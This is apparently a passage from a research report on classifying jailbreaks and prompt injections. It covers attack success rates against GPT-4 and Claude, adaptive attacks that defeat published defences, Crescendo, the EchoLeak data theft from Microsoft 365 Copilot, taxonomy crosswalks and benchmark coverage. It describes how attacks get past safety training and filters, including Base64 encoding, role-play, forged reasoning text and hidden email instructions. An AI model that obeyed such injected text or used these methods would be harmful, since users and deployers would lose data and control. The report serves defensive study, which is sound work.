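Here *R* is the reward for answers that human raters prefer, *D* measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and *L* measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. *β* and *γ* set the weights of *D* and *L*. Training the model to refuse harmful requests raises *R*. But if the earlier version would almost never have refused at that point in a reply, the change also raises *D*, which counts against the change. The same trade-off exists in a model of any size. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may need to include human values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards.

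Mismatched generalization could get worse as models grow, because a larger model can handle more kinds of input and developers have to extend safety training to all of them. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Vassilev and colleagues group NIST's manual methods under these two causes, with role-play under competing objectives and special encoding under mismatched generalization. A developer can use this grouping to see what kind of training might help, but an analyst can't see a cause in the text of an attack. Wei and colleagues' own examples are hard to separate by cause. They attribute an instruction to avoid long words to competing objectives, and a request for an unusual output format to mismatched generalization, although both are instructions about how the model should write its answer.

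Both explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the details of their models secret. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as not sufficiently understood. It refines the two explanations by comparing the domains of language that a model encounters at different stages of training.

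### What the 2023 experiment found

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. These requests were difficult targets because the companies had used such examples to guide safety training. The researchers labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of on-topic answers.

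| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The request without changes | 3% | 0% |
| An agreeable opening phrase | 22% | 0% |
| "Hello!" as the opening phrase | 6% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| The largest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with "Hello!" supports the first explanation, since an opening that didn't express agreement worked less often. But the test used only 32 requests, and the difference was between seven successes and two. The Base64 attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 when the reply was also encoded, but on only 9% when the reply was in plain English. The form of the reply should matter less if the attack worked only because the model couldn't recognise an encoded request as harmful. Wei and colleagues suggest that what a model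 has already written also influences whether it refuses, as it does with an agreeable opening.

Claude resisted every role-play attack, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. This training also made Claude refuse a harmless request that used the same role-play, and it didn't protect the model from other attack methods.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic answer to only 3% of the Base64 requests, mostly because it couldn't read them. Hong and colleagues found the same effect in their 2026 tests.

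To check that the attacks weren't tailored to the 32 requests, Wei and colleagues tried the best three on 317 new ones. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the new requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. All these figures describe models from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. They count any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not. Rawat and colleagues warn that a model that responds to a request for malware with nonsensical code may count as jailbroken but poses no real threat.

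### Attack and defence in 2025 and 2026

Many old prompts have stopped working. Krantz and Jonker say that developers' ongoing model updates have blocked most versions of "do anything now", a once-popular role-play prompt. Attackers now use other methods, including conversations that start innocently. In one such method, Crescendo, each message asks for slightly more than the last, and the model tends to continue the pattern of its own earlier replies. Wei and colleagues had left attacks over several messages as an open question.

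*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined. The paper attributes this to mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers the individual techniques but a combination can fall outside what the model learned. Developers can't train against every combination because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of techniques.

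Published defences have also done poorly against attackers who adapt to them. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The original tests typically used fixed prompts. Against one defence, Circuit Breaker, 8% of fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 100% of automated attacks that adapted to it. For Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, the figures were 28% and 99%. Even against the most resistant of the 12, 71% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The 500 human participants in a contest with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all the defences.

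Nasr and colleagues hope that stricter tests will lead to reliable defences, but Willison doubts this will happen soon. His view fits the results, although the attackers in these tests could make many attempts. A company can make repeated attempts harder by closing the accounts of users who keep trying.

Anthropic has reported better results for a narrower aim. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained separate models to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, which here means one method that gets answers to most of the forbidden questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A later version refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unprotected model and needed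 23.7% more computing power to run.

These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues because the two teams counted different things. A defence can let through many individual answers and still have no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's measure suits a danger that requires many detailed answers, such as building a weapon. It would be too lenient for Maria's company, which could suffer serious harm from a single successful attack.

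### One category or two

The best argument for a single category is that jailbreaks and injections use many of the same methods. MITRE's list of jailbreaking strategies includes telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, which is also the standard example of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis exclude collections of jailbreaks from their data, but their taxonomy still includes personas, orders not to refuse and unreadable strings, all of which began in jailbreak research and now appear in injections. Willison says adversarial suffixes can also get past defences against injection.

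Jailbreaks and injections may also share a cause. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, the attacker asked for drug-making instructions and added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, citing an absurd policy that allowed the request. This is a jailbreak by its goal, but it worked because the model mistook the user's text for its own, which is also how many injections work. According to Willison, rewording such text so that it kept its meaning but no longer resembled the model's reasoning reduced the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

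A single category also makes reporting easier, because an employee who sees a chatbot break a rule rarely knows whether the rule came from the system prompt or from the model's training. Many people already treat "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as synonyms. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) blames the name he chose, because people who don't know about SQL injection assume that "prompt injection" means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is closer to jailbreaking.

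The argument for two categories is that the distinction matters after an attack is reported, because the two kinds of attack usually harm different people. A jailbreak usually endangers the public and the reputation of the company that runs the chatbot, while an injection like the theft of Maria's notes harms the user and her employer. In 2024 Willison considered injection far more serious, because a jailbreak usually led to nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot and he knew of no crime that had depended on a jailbreak. That comparison is weaker now that models can give much more help with a cyberattack.

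Different people also have to fix the two problems. OWASP recommends safeguards in the system prompt and input handling against injection, and continual updates to training and safety mechanisms against jailbreaking. Maria's company rents its model, so it can add the safeguards but can't update the training or safety mechanisms. Willison calls pleading with the model in the system prompt "prompt begging" and considers it useless, so the company would do better to limit what the assistant can do.

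Meta proposed one such limit in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it can access sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Maria's assistant has all three, so it should ask her before it sends anything. Willison likes the rule but notes that an agent which reads untrusted material and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. The rule would not prevent a chatbot from writing the napalm recipe, because that requires no private data or tools.

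Mixing up the categories can also lead a company to buy the wrong product. Willison warns that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may block the story about the grandmother but allow an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Nothing in that email is harmful in itself. He also worries that people who dislike safety filters will dismiss injection as a censorship issue, even though they too would want an assistant that doesn't obey strangers.

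The arguments for two categories are stronger for anyone choosing a defence, while the arguments for a single category mostly concern how attacks work and how people report them. A company can accept all reports under one heading, such as "prompt attack", and then have an analyst record whether the model produced something it was trained to refuse and whether the attacker's text overrode instructions from the developer or the user. Both happened when the web page made Maria's assistant write phishing emails. The company would report the failed refusal to the model's provider and would itself restrict the assistant's access to her contacts.

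## Matching one catalogue's categories to another's

Suppose Maria's company has sorted a year of incidents by IBM's types, and a customer asks for the figures in OWASP's categories. The company could reread and reclassify every incident, or it could convert the existing labels with a crosswalk, a table that matches one scheme's categories to another's. Conversion works well when two categories cover the same attacks, but most categories for prompt attacks overlap only partly.

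### Five kinds of match

Many crosswalks, including IBM's, use five kinds of match from SKOS, a web standard for describing vocabularies. Most of the examples below come from IBM's data. In these examples, "NIST" means a NIST document on managing generative AI that lists 12 broad risks, not the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues.

- **Exact:** both categories cover the same things. IBM's "hallucination" is an exact match for NIST's "confabulation".
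- **Close:** the categories are similar enough to swap for some purposes, such as a search. IBM's "toxic output" is a close match for NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content".
- **Broad:** the other category is wider. IBM's "evasion attack" has a broad match in NIST's "information security".
- **Narrow:** the other category is more specific. This is the evasion match seen from NIST's side.
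- **Related:** the categories have some connection, but none of the other four labels fits. IBM's "evasion attack" is related to "human", a category for risks that people cause, in a collection of AI risks from MIT.

A crosswalk that records only that two categories "match" hides how they differ. A screenshot in the paper by Bagehorn and colleagues shows a hallucination page that lists both NIST's confabulation and OWASP's overreliance under "Related Risks". Confabulation is another name for hallucination, but overreliance means that people trust a model too much.

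### Why chaining matches can go wrong

A crosswalk from IBM to OWASP can safely be combined with one from OWASP to MITRE when the matches are exact. This also works when each category contains the one before it, since any attack in the smallest category must also be in the largest. Most other combinations are unreliable.

Close matches become less reliable when they are chained together. Suppose categories *A*, *B* and *C* contain 100 attacks each, *A* shares 80 with *B*, and *B* shares 80 with *C*. *A* and *C* may then share as few as 60. Each further step can remove another 20, so after five steps the first and last categories may have nothing in common. SKOS rules therefore don't allow software to infer a close match between *A* and *C* from the other two matches. BioPortal, a library of biomedical vocabularies, repeats the standard's explanation that this avoids "compound errors".

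Chains of mappings fail sooner when they go from a narrow category to a broad one and back. IBM's social hacking and specialized tokens both fall largely within OWASP's prompt injection. Mapping a polite appeal to authority from IBM's scheme to OWASP's and back could therefore move it from social hacking to specialized tokens, the category for unreadable strings.

Related matches are the least reliable. In IBM's data, jailbreaking and prompt injection are both related to MIT's "post-deployment", a category for risks that occur once a model is in use. Another 39 IBM risks are related to the same category, including copyright infringement and impact on the environment. A program that followed two related matches in a row would therefore treat jailbreaking as related to both.

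### IBM's AI Atlas Nexus

IBM stores these matches in a free collection of software and data. The collection is now called AI Atlas Nexus, according to AI Alliance's *AI Atlas Nexus*, but many documents still use its old name, Risk Atlas Nexus. *Risk Atlas Nexus*, by Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, describes a system that takes a description of a planned use of AI, estimates which risks apply and suggests ways to reduce them.

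In a run from 27 November 2025, the software contained 556 risks from 11 taxonomies, including IBM's Risk Atlas and OWASP's 2025 list but not MITRE ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Format may be one obstacle to including them. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that IBM's atlas is machine-readable, while NIST's taxonomy exists only as text. Someone would have to convert it before a program could use it.

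IBM records the matches in SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* explains that an SSSOM file starts with general information, such as the licence and date, followed by a list of matches. Each match can name the two categories, the kind of match, how it was made, its author, the date and comments. One sample entry lists the risk "Violent Crimes" as related to IBM's "harmful output" and states that a person made the match. These details let users judge how much to trust a match. However, the risk entries that the software prints show only the kind of match, not whether a person or a program proposed it.

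The distinction matters because the software can propose matches itself, either by comparing numerical representations of the descriptions or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM calls human verification of the results essential, and its *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* tells contributors to check their matches before adding them.

Some matches in the data still look doubtful. For example, "Violent crimes", a category from the safety benchmark AILuminate, is listed as related to OWASP's "sensitive information disclosure" and to an IBM category about whether answers stick to their source documents.

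The data also has gaps. The 41 IBM risks related to "post-deployment" include jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt priming, but not direct instructions, specialized tokens or social hacking, even though these also happen once a model is in use. The most likely reason is that people made the matches before IBM added those entries.

Even so, following a single match can be useful. In IBM's guide, a search for recommended actions against toxic output returns none. Collecting the actions attached to the matching risks in other taxonomies produces 47 suggestions, or 36 without repeats. All but three come from two close matches in NIST's document. A compliance officer who knew only IBM's name for the risk would otherwise have had to search that document by hand. The method would help less with evasion attacks, because actions for NIST's whole "information security" category may have little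 to do with evasion.

### Other crosswalks

OWASP's larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls, or protective measures, in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS. It can help Maria's company find gaps in its protection. It is less suitable for converting incident counts, because a link between a vulnerability and a control doesn't mean that two categories cover the same attacks.

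NIST lists crosswalks by outside groups for its general AI Risk Management Framework, not for its taxonomy of attacks. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, NIST staff check that each one reflects the framework accurately, covers a resource that is free to use and doesn't advertise a product.

Smaller crosswalks can classify nearly the same attack differently. *AI Security Risks*, from the security company Robust Intelligence, matches direct prompt injection to one OWASP entry and the ATLAS code of the same name. Ziran, an open-source testing tool, gives its basic instruction override one OWASP entry but four ATLAS codes. taoq-ai's *MITRE ATLAS Mapping* lists these as prompt injection, direct prompt injection, jailbreaking and prompt crafting. The second is already part of the first, and jailbreaking may not apply because an override doesn't need to defeat any safety training. A company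 that counted attacks by code would count this one four times. Ziran's developers automatically reject any new attack without an ATLAS code, but this check doesn't detect wrong codes.

Crosswalks also go out of date, partly because OWASP reuses its numbers. The overreliance entry on IBM's hallucination page was LLM09 in OWASP's first list, but LLM09 now covers weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. A crosswalk therefore needs review whenever either scheme changes.

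### How 44 schemes compare

Damianakis and Psounis made the broadest comparison of attack categories. They looked for every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaking published between 2022 and September 2026. They extracted 1,488 categories from 44 of these and compared each with the six construction classes of PIAtlas.

Of the 1,488 categories, 779 (52%) match at least one PIAtlas class. The other 709 are based on other features of an attack, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text arrives. They can't be translated into PIAtlas because a label such as "data theft" gives no information about the attack's wording.

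It is also easy for a category to match one of six broad classes. Social hacking and specialized tokens, for example, both match OWASP's prompt injection but have little else in common. The schemes vary greatly in detail. HackAPrompt, which grew out of a public competition, has 29 techniques, while another scheme puts most handwritten attacks under the single heading "manual template". Damianakis and Psounis were comparing the categories with their own taxonomy, so an independent team might match some of them differently.

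A published table covering 29 of the schemes separates the classes each scheme names as a category from those that appear only in its examples or as one option among several. MITRE ATLAS is one of the eight schemes that name structural spoofing. NIST's and OWASP's schemes don't, so an analyst who reclassifies a forged developer message under either one will lose the fact that it was forged.

### IBM's prompt attacks in four other schemes

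The table matches IBM's nine prompt attacks and jailbreaking to the other main schemes. "Exact" means the definitions cover essentially the same attacks. "Partial" means they overlap or one contains the other, and "absent" means the scheme has no category for the feature that defines IBM's entry.

| IBM entry | OWASP Top 10 (2026) | MITRE ATLAS | NIST | PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: direct prompt injection or jailbreak | Partial: direct prompting attack | Partial: instruction manipulation |
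| Indirect instructions | Partial: prompt injection | Exact: indirect prompt injection | Exact: indirect prompt injection | Absent: delivery |
| Prompt injection | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: the whole scheme, not one class |
| Prompt leaking | Partial: exposure of hidden context | Exact: extraction of the system prompt | Exact: prompt extraction | Absent: goal |
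| Prompt priming | Partial: sensitive information disclosure | Partial: techniques for leaking data | Partial: privacy attacks | Partial: structural spoofing, if the examples are invented exchanges |
| Encoded interactions | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: prompt obfuscation | Partial: special encoding | Partial: obfuscation or output coercion |
| Context overload | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: jailbreak | Partial: direct prompting attack | Partial: structural spoofing or obfuscation |
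| Social hacking | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: jailbreak | Partial: role-play and similar methods | Partial: mainly social engineering or scenario framing |
| Specialized tokens | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: jailbreak | Partial: optimisation-based attacks | Partial: obfuscation |
| Jailbreaking | Partial: prompt injection | Partial: jailbreak | Partial: direct prompting attacks for misuse | Absent: goal and target |

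The PIAtlas column has the best support. Damianakis and Psounis state rules for every kind of attack in it except prompt priming, though their rules concern attacks rather than IBM's entries. Robust Intelligence's crosswalk supports the OWASP and MITRE matches for prompt injection, at least for the direct kind. The other matches are inferred from the definitions, and another reader could reasonably change some of them.

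Only four of the 40 matches are exact. They pair IBM's categories for indirect instructions and prompt leaking with equivalent categories in MITRE and NIST. IBM defines indirect instructions by how they are delivered and prompt leaking by its goal, rather than defining either by wording.

IBM's and MITRE's jailbreaking categories match almost exactly. However, IBM's definition includes failed attempts and MITRE's includes attackers who change the model itself, so the pair would probably count as a close match in SKOS.

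The partial matches cause different problems depending on the direction of the conversion. Maria's company could relabel most of its encoded, overlong and persuasive attacks as OWASP's prompt injection with little error, but it couldn't recover the original types from OWASP's label. One IBM type may also split into several PIAtlas classes. For example, IBM's encoded interactions include both requests in Morse code and demands for the answer as a data file. PIAtlas classifies the first as obfuscation and the second as output coercion, so converting them correctly requires rereading the prompts.

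### EchoLeak in each scheme

A real attack can show how much information each scheme preserves. In 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's email and documents. The attacker sends the user an email with instructions that seem to be routine steps for the recipient, which helps the email get past a classifier that screens for prompt injection. The email also includes a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. If Copilot later retrieves the email while answering a question, it can follow the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image. The user's browser then loads the image, which sends the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

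EchoLeak's official number, CVE-2025-32711, identifies one vulnerability in one product. An administrator can use it to look up the fix, but not to compare EchoLeak with attacks on other products. The table shows how the classification schemes would record the attack. Damianakis and Psounis published the PIAtlas labels, but the other rows are inferences.

| Scheme | Likely labels | Information preserved | Information lost |
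|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Indirect instructions; revealing confidential information | The instructions came from outside material and exposed secrets | The excuse about compliance and the use of an image |
| OWASP Top 10 | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; improper output handling | The weaknesses that a developer can fix | The order of events and the excuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, with techniques for delivering the email and getting the data out | The order of events and the routes in and out | The excuse |
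| NIST | Indirect prompt injection with a privacy objective | The attacker's goal and control over something the model reads | The wording and the route out |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation; social engineering | How the attacker constructed the text | The email, the theft and the image |
| Promptware kill chain | Initial access; actions on the objective | How far the attack went | The wording and the weaknesses |

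Whether EchoLeak was also a jailbreak depends on the definition. It got past a classifier, so an analyst using IBM's or MITRE's definition could label it a jailbreak. The definitions from Willison and from Damianakis and Psounis would exclude it, because nothing suggests that Copilot produced content its safety training had taught it to refuse.

The most distinctive part of the wording is that it addresses the human recipient. Even in PIAtlas, the class label alone doesn't distinguish this trick from a plain command, because Damianakis and Psounis classify both as instruction manipulation.

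No crosswalk could produce all of these records from just one of them. The PIAtlas labels don't show that the text arrived by email or that data was at risk, so they aren't enough to derive the NIST label. The NIST label would fit thousands of differently worded attacks. An analyst with the original email and a log of what Copilot did could fill in every row. Maria's company should therefore keep that evidence for its own incidents, use a crosswalk to find candidate labels, and check those labels against the evidence.

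## Whether the categories are applied consistently and cover real attacks

If analysts label the same attack differently, a change in the category totals may only mean that someone new did the labelling. Researchers check for this by having two people, or a person and a program, label the same attacks independently.

### How kappa measures agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the two labellers agree. It can mislead, because two people who answered "yes" to every question without reading the attacks would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

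κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement, and *pₑ* is the share expected if each labeller assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Damianakis and Psounis used kappa to check their labels. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 first labelled 8,663 attack texts with the classes and techniques of PIAtlas, quoting the words that supported each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers.

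The person and the model agreed on instruction manipulation in 299 of the 300 texts. But each found it in about 98% of the texts, so chance alone would have produced 95.8% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.9967 − 0.9576) / (1 − 0.9576), or 0.92. Two more disagreements could have lowered kappa to about 0.76 while leaving raw agreement at 99%. They agreed less often on obfuscation, in 95.3% of texts, but kappa was almost as high, at 0.90, because obfuscation is rarer and chance would have produced only 54% agreement.

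### Two tests of agreement

Iyer and colleagues tested classifications made by a language model, which had extracted attacks from research papers and sorted them into 507 end categories, each within one of 24 broader cells. Two experts independently reviewed 115 of these classifications and proposed better ones where they disagreed with the model.

| Test | Level of detail | Identical labels | Kappa |
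|---|---|---|---|
| PIAtlas, one person against a model, 300 texts | 6 classes | 87% | 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the class |
| PIAtlas, the same texts | 34 techniques | 56% | Not reported |
| Iyer and colleagues, two experts, 115 attacks | 24 cells | 86% | 0.84 |
| Iyer and colleagues, the same attacks | 507 end categories | 70% | 0.70 |

Agreement fell in both tests as the categories became finer. In PIAtlas a text can have several labels, and two sets of labels are identical only if they match on every one, which means six yes-or-no decisions at the class level. The person and the model agreed on 97.7% of these decisions. If disagreements were independent, the full set would match in 0.977⁶, or 87%, of texts, which is the rate Damianakis and Psounis found. With 34 techniques, even 98.3% agreement on each decision would produce identical sets for only 56% of texts. The low figure for techniques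 therefore doesn't have to mean that any particular technique is badly defined.

In the test by Iyer and colleagues, each attack had one end category, and the experts chose different ones for 34 attacks. In 18 of these cases, both choices belonged to the same cell, so the experts agreed at that coarser level. Much of the disagreement came from habit. In 29 of the 34 cases, one expert accepted the model's answer while the other wanted a more specific category from the same branch. A few attacks were harder to classify. For instance, when an attacker gets a model to reveal the documents it has retrieved, one expert may classify the attack as hijacking a system and the other as stealing information.

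A company that wants to compare attacks from one quarter to the next should count them by broad class, because small changes in the counts for individual techniques may be noise. It can still record the techniques to help testers find similar attacks.

Both tests probably overstate how well independent annotators would agree. Damianakis helped design PIAtlas, so the test on 300 texts shows that a model can apply the rules much as one of their creators does. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that a single human annotator can't show how well people agree with one another. The two experts who worked with Iyer and colleagues reviewed the same suggested answers, which may have made their choices more alike. Claude wasn't perfectly consistent either, assigning the same set of techniques both times to 83% of the 64 texts it labelled twice.

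Neither study tested the categories of IBM, OWASP or MITRE, so their figures don't show how consistently people apply those categories. Agreement on IBM's types could well be lower, because they overlap and IBM has no rule for choosing between them. Users of OWASP's much broader entry for prompt injection would probably agree more often but learn less from the label.

### MLCommons allows one label per prompt

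MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems, has a strict rule meant to make labels consistent. Version 0.7 of its jailbreak taxonomy, published in February 2026, assigns each prompt to exactly one end category, or leaf. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, describe four families of leaves:

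- **Perturbation** changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning. This family includes reusable strings that an algorithm has found, such as adversarial suffixes.
- **Encoding abuse** hides the request in a code such as Base64, in invisible characters or in a data format.
- **Overt carriers** openly try to displace the safety rules, for example with an order to ignore them or an unrestricted persona.
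- **Composition and ordering** depends on how the parts of a prompt are arranged. An attacker may surround a harmful request with harmless material, or split it into fragments for the model to join.

The taxonomy covers only single messages from a user. It leaves out multi-turn conversations and instructions hidden in outside material, so it has no category for the email that steals Maria's notes.

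Maple and colleagues adopted the single-leaf rule to measure a model's resistance to each kind of attack separately. Counting a prompt in two categories makes the test seem to cover more than it does, and a success can't be credited to either technique. Version 0.5 grouped prompts under loose descriptive labels, and its users had trouble telling which kinds of attack a model resisted. Without stable categories, they also couldn't tell whether a better score came from a better model or a different mix of prompts.

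The rule suits prompts that the testers make themselves. In MLCommons's method, testers give the model a plain harmful request, record its response, then alter the request and test again. A tester who applies a single alteration knows which leaf the new prompt belongs to.

An analyst who finds a prompt in a log has to decide which technique is dominant. Suppose an employee asks Maria's assistant to play a character who writes phishing emails, and puts part of the request in Base64. One analyst might choose overt carriers and another encoding abuse, although both noticed the character and the Base64. If they could use several labels, they would choose the same ones. The rule therefore prevents disagreement over how many labels to give, but creates disagreement over which technique is dominant.

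Maple and colleagues leave the hardest cases, prompts that combine techniques with no clearly dominant one, for a later version of their taxonomy. They also kept revising the categories until every attack they had collected fitted exactly one leaf. Because they required this fit before finishing the taxonomy, it is weak evidence that new attacks will also fit.

### How often attacks combine techniques

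Damianakis and Psounis found that only 38% of the attack texts in public benchmarks belonged to a single PIAtlas class. The median text combined two classes and three techniques. When a text combines classes, one of them is nearly always instruction manipulation. If that class is set aside, roughly three-quarters of the texts have at most one class left, and a single label would lose little information.

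In LLMail-Inject, the email assistant competition, only about a quarter of the attack texts had at most one class besides instruction manipulation. The average text belonged to 3.3 classes, compared with 1.9 in the benchmarks. The comparison is rough, because these texts are prompt injections and MLCommons's taxonomy covers jailbreaks. But it suggests that a single label works worst for texts from the attackers a company should worry about most, those who keep adjusting their text to beat a defence.

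In a table of 29 schemes, Damianakis and Psounis list only four, including MLCommons's, that give each attack a single category. The others let an attack belong to several categories, combine categories, or describe an attack by several separate properties. In 0DIN's programme for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, each report can have one or more labels, each consisting of a category, a strategy and a technique, according to the documentation page *Taxonomies Tab*.

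A single label per attack is better for controlled tests, which aim to show what one technique does. These tests should also include deliberate combinations of techniques, which can succeed where single techniques fail. Several labels are better for records of real incidents because they preserve what happened. A company that needs percentages to add up to 100% can mark one label as the main one and keep the rest.

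MLCommons has not yet shown what its rule achieves in a full benchmark. The February publication contained no model scores, and MLCommons said it was not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues explain that the automated judges grading models' answers may be less reliable for some kinds of attack than for others, so a ranking could mislead. For example, a judge that can't read an encoded answer might record a successful attack as a failure. They planned a version 1.0 that would cover the whole taxonomy and check the judges separately for each family of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis were still citing version 0.7 in October 2026.

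### Twenty-nine names for one attack

Analysts can only count attacks consistently if they recognise when two names refer to the same attack. Iyer and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers published between early 2023 and the first half of 2026, then merged the mentions into 2,521 groups.

GCG, an algorithm for finding adversarial suffixes, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. Some of these are probably abbreviations and variant spellings, but even those can make a search miss relevant papers. One name can also refer to two attacks. Two research teams have used "AutoDAN", one for a gradient-based search for readable prompts and the other for a genetic algorithm that evolves whole prompts.

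Loose naming makes attacks seem more novel than they are. Iyer and colleagues reviewed 76 suspicious or conflicting claims that an attack was new and corrected 33 of them. Five concerned attacks that researchers had reinvented without crediting the earlier work.

The total of 2,521 is an estimate. A manual check of 13 papers found that Gemini had extracted 76 of the 85 attacks they described, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. The collection also included only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in another survey, although other papers in the collection described the techniques from the 18 missing ones. The 507 end categories vary in how specific they are, and one, for altered images, contains 126 distinct attacks.

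### What public benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues audited public benchmarks with a matrix of their 507 end categories. The four rows are the attacker's targets. They come from STRIDE, a long-established checklist of security threats, minus two threats the researchers considered irrelevant to attacks on a running model. The six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around, such as safety training for persuasion and input filters for obfuscation.

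An attack belongs in the first row, where the target is safety, if it succeeds once the model writes harmful text. It belongs in the second row, where the target is the system, if the model has to do something, such as call a tool. For example, a request for the text of a phishing email falls in the first row, and an order to send it falls in the second.

The table shows the number of end categories in each cell and which cells three major benchmarks test. HarmBench covers the tested cells in the first row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, both cover the other two tested cells.

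| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio and video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

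The three benchmarks together cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench tests two of those six only partly, and excluding them leaves four. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, cover no additional cells.

This 25% counts every cell equally, whether it contains one kind of attack or 125. Counting end categories instead raises the benchmarks' coverage to about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of categories reflects how much attention researchers have paid to a threat, and a neglected threat may still be serious. That is a fair objection to the 80%, but counting cells equally doesn't measure danger either. Many of the attacks on model internals require access that an outsider wouldn't have to the model Maria's company rents. The matrix is more useful for finding kinds of attack that nobody tests, such as those that disrupt a service,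 than for estimating how much of the risk the tests cover.

The matrix has a problem in its cell for stealing information through indirect injection. The cell has no end categories, and Iyer and colleagues describe it as a gap in the literature they collected. Yet they count two benchmarks as testing it, and the theft of Maria's notes seems to belong there too. They apparently filed such attacks under hijacking when they sorted the literature, because the model has to act, but went by the attacker's goal when they sorted the benchmarks. Removing the cell would barely change the overall result, but it shows that the same attack can end up in different places under two reasonable rules, even within one study.

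Damianakis and Psounis audited some of the same benchmarks by how their attack texts are constructed. AgentDojo and InjecAgent reach the same two of the matrix's 24 cells, but AgentDojo's attack texts cover four of the six PIAtlas classes, while InjecAgent's cover only two. A claim that a benchmark has good coverage therefore means little unless it names the classification scheme.

### What attackers do when they face a defence

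Benchmarks usually use attacks written in advance, but participants in LLMail-Inject could see whether an attack had worked and try again. The assistant they attacked had defences including classifiers for malicious prompts, markings on untrusted text, a detector that checked whether the model had drifted from its task, and a language model acting as a judge.

The table compares 4,663 attack texts from 13 benchmarks with a sample of 4,000 from the competition. The last column shows how many of 13 publicly disclosed incidents involved each class, excluding variants of the original attacks. All labels come from Damianakis and Psounis.

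| PIAtlas class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | Disclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 13 of 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

The largest difference is in obfuscation. People have good reason to disguise their text when a filter checks for suspicious wording, and a benchmark with few disguised attacks barely tests whether a filter can catch them. Labelling errors explain only a small part of the gap. Claude found obfuscation somewhat more often than Damianakis did, and correcting for this lowers the competition's figure from 69% to 63%.

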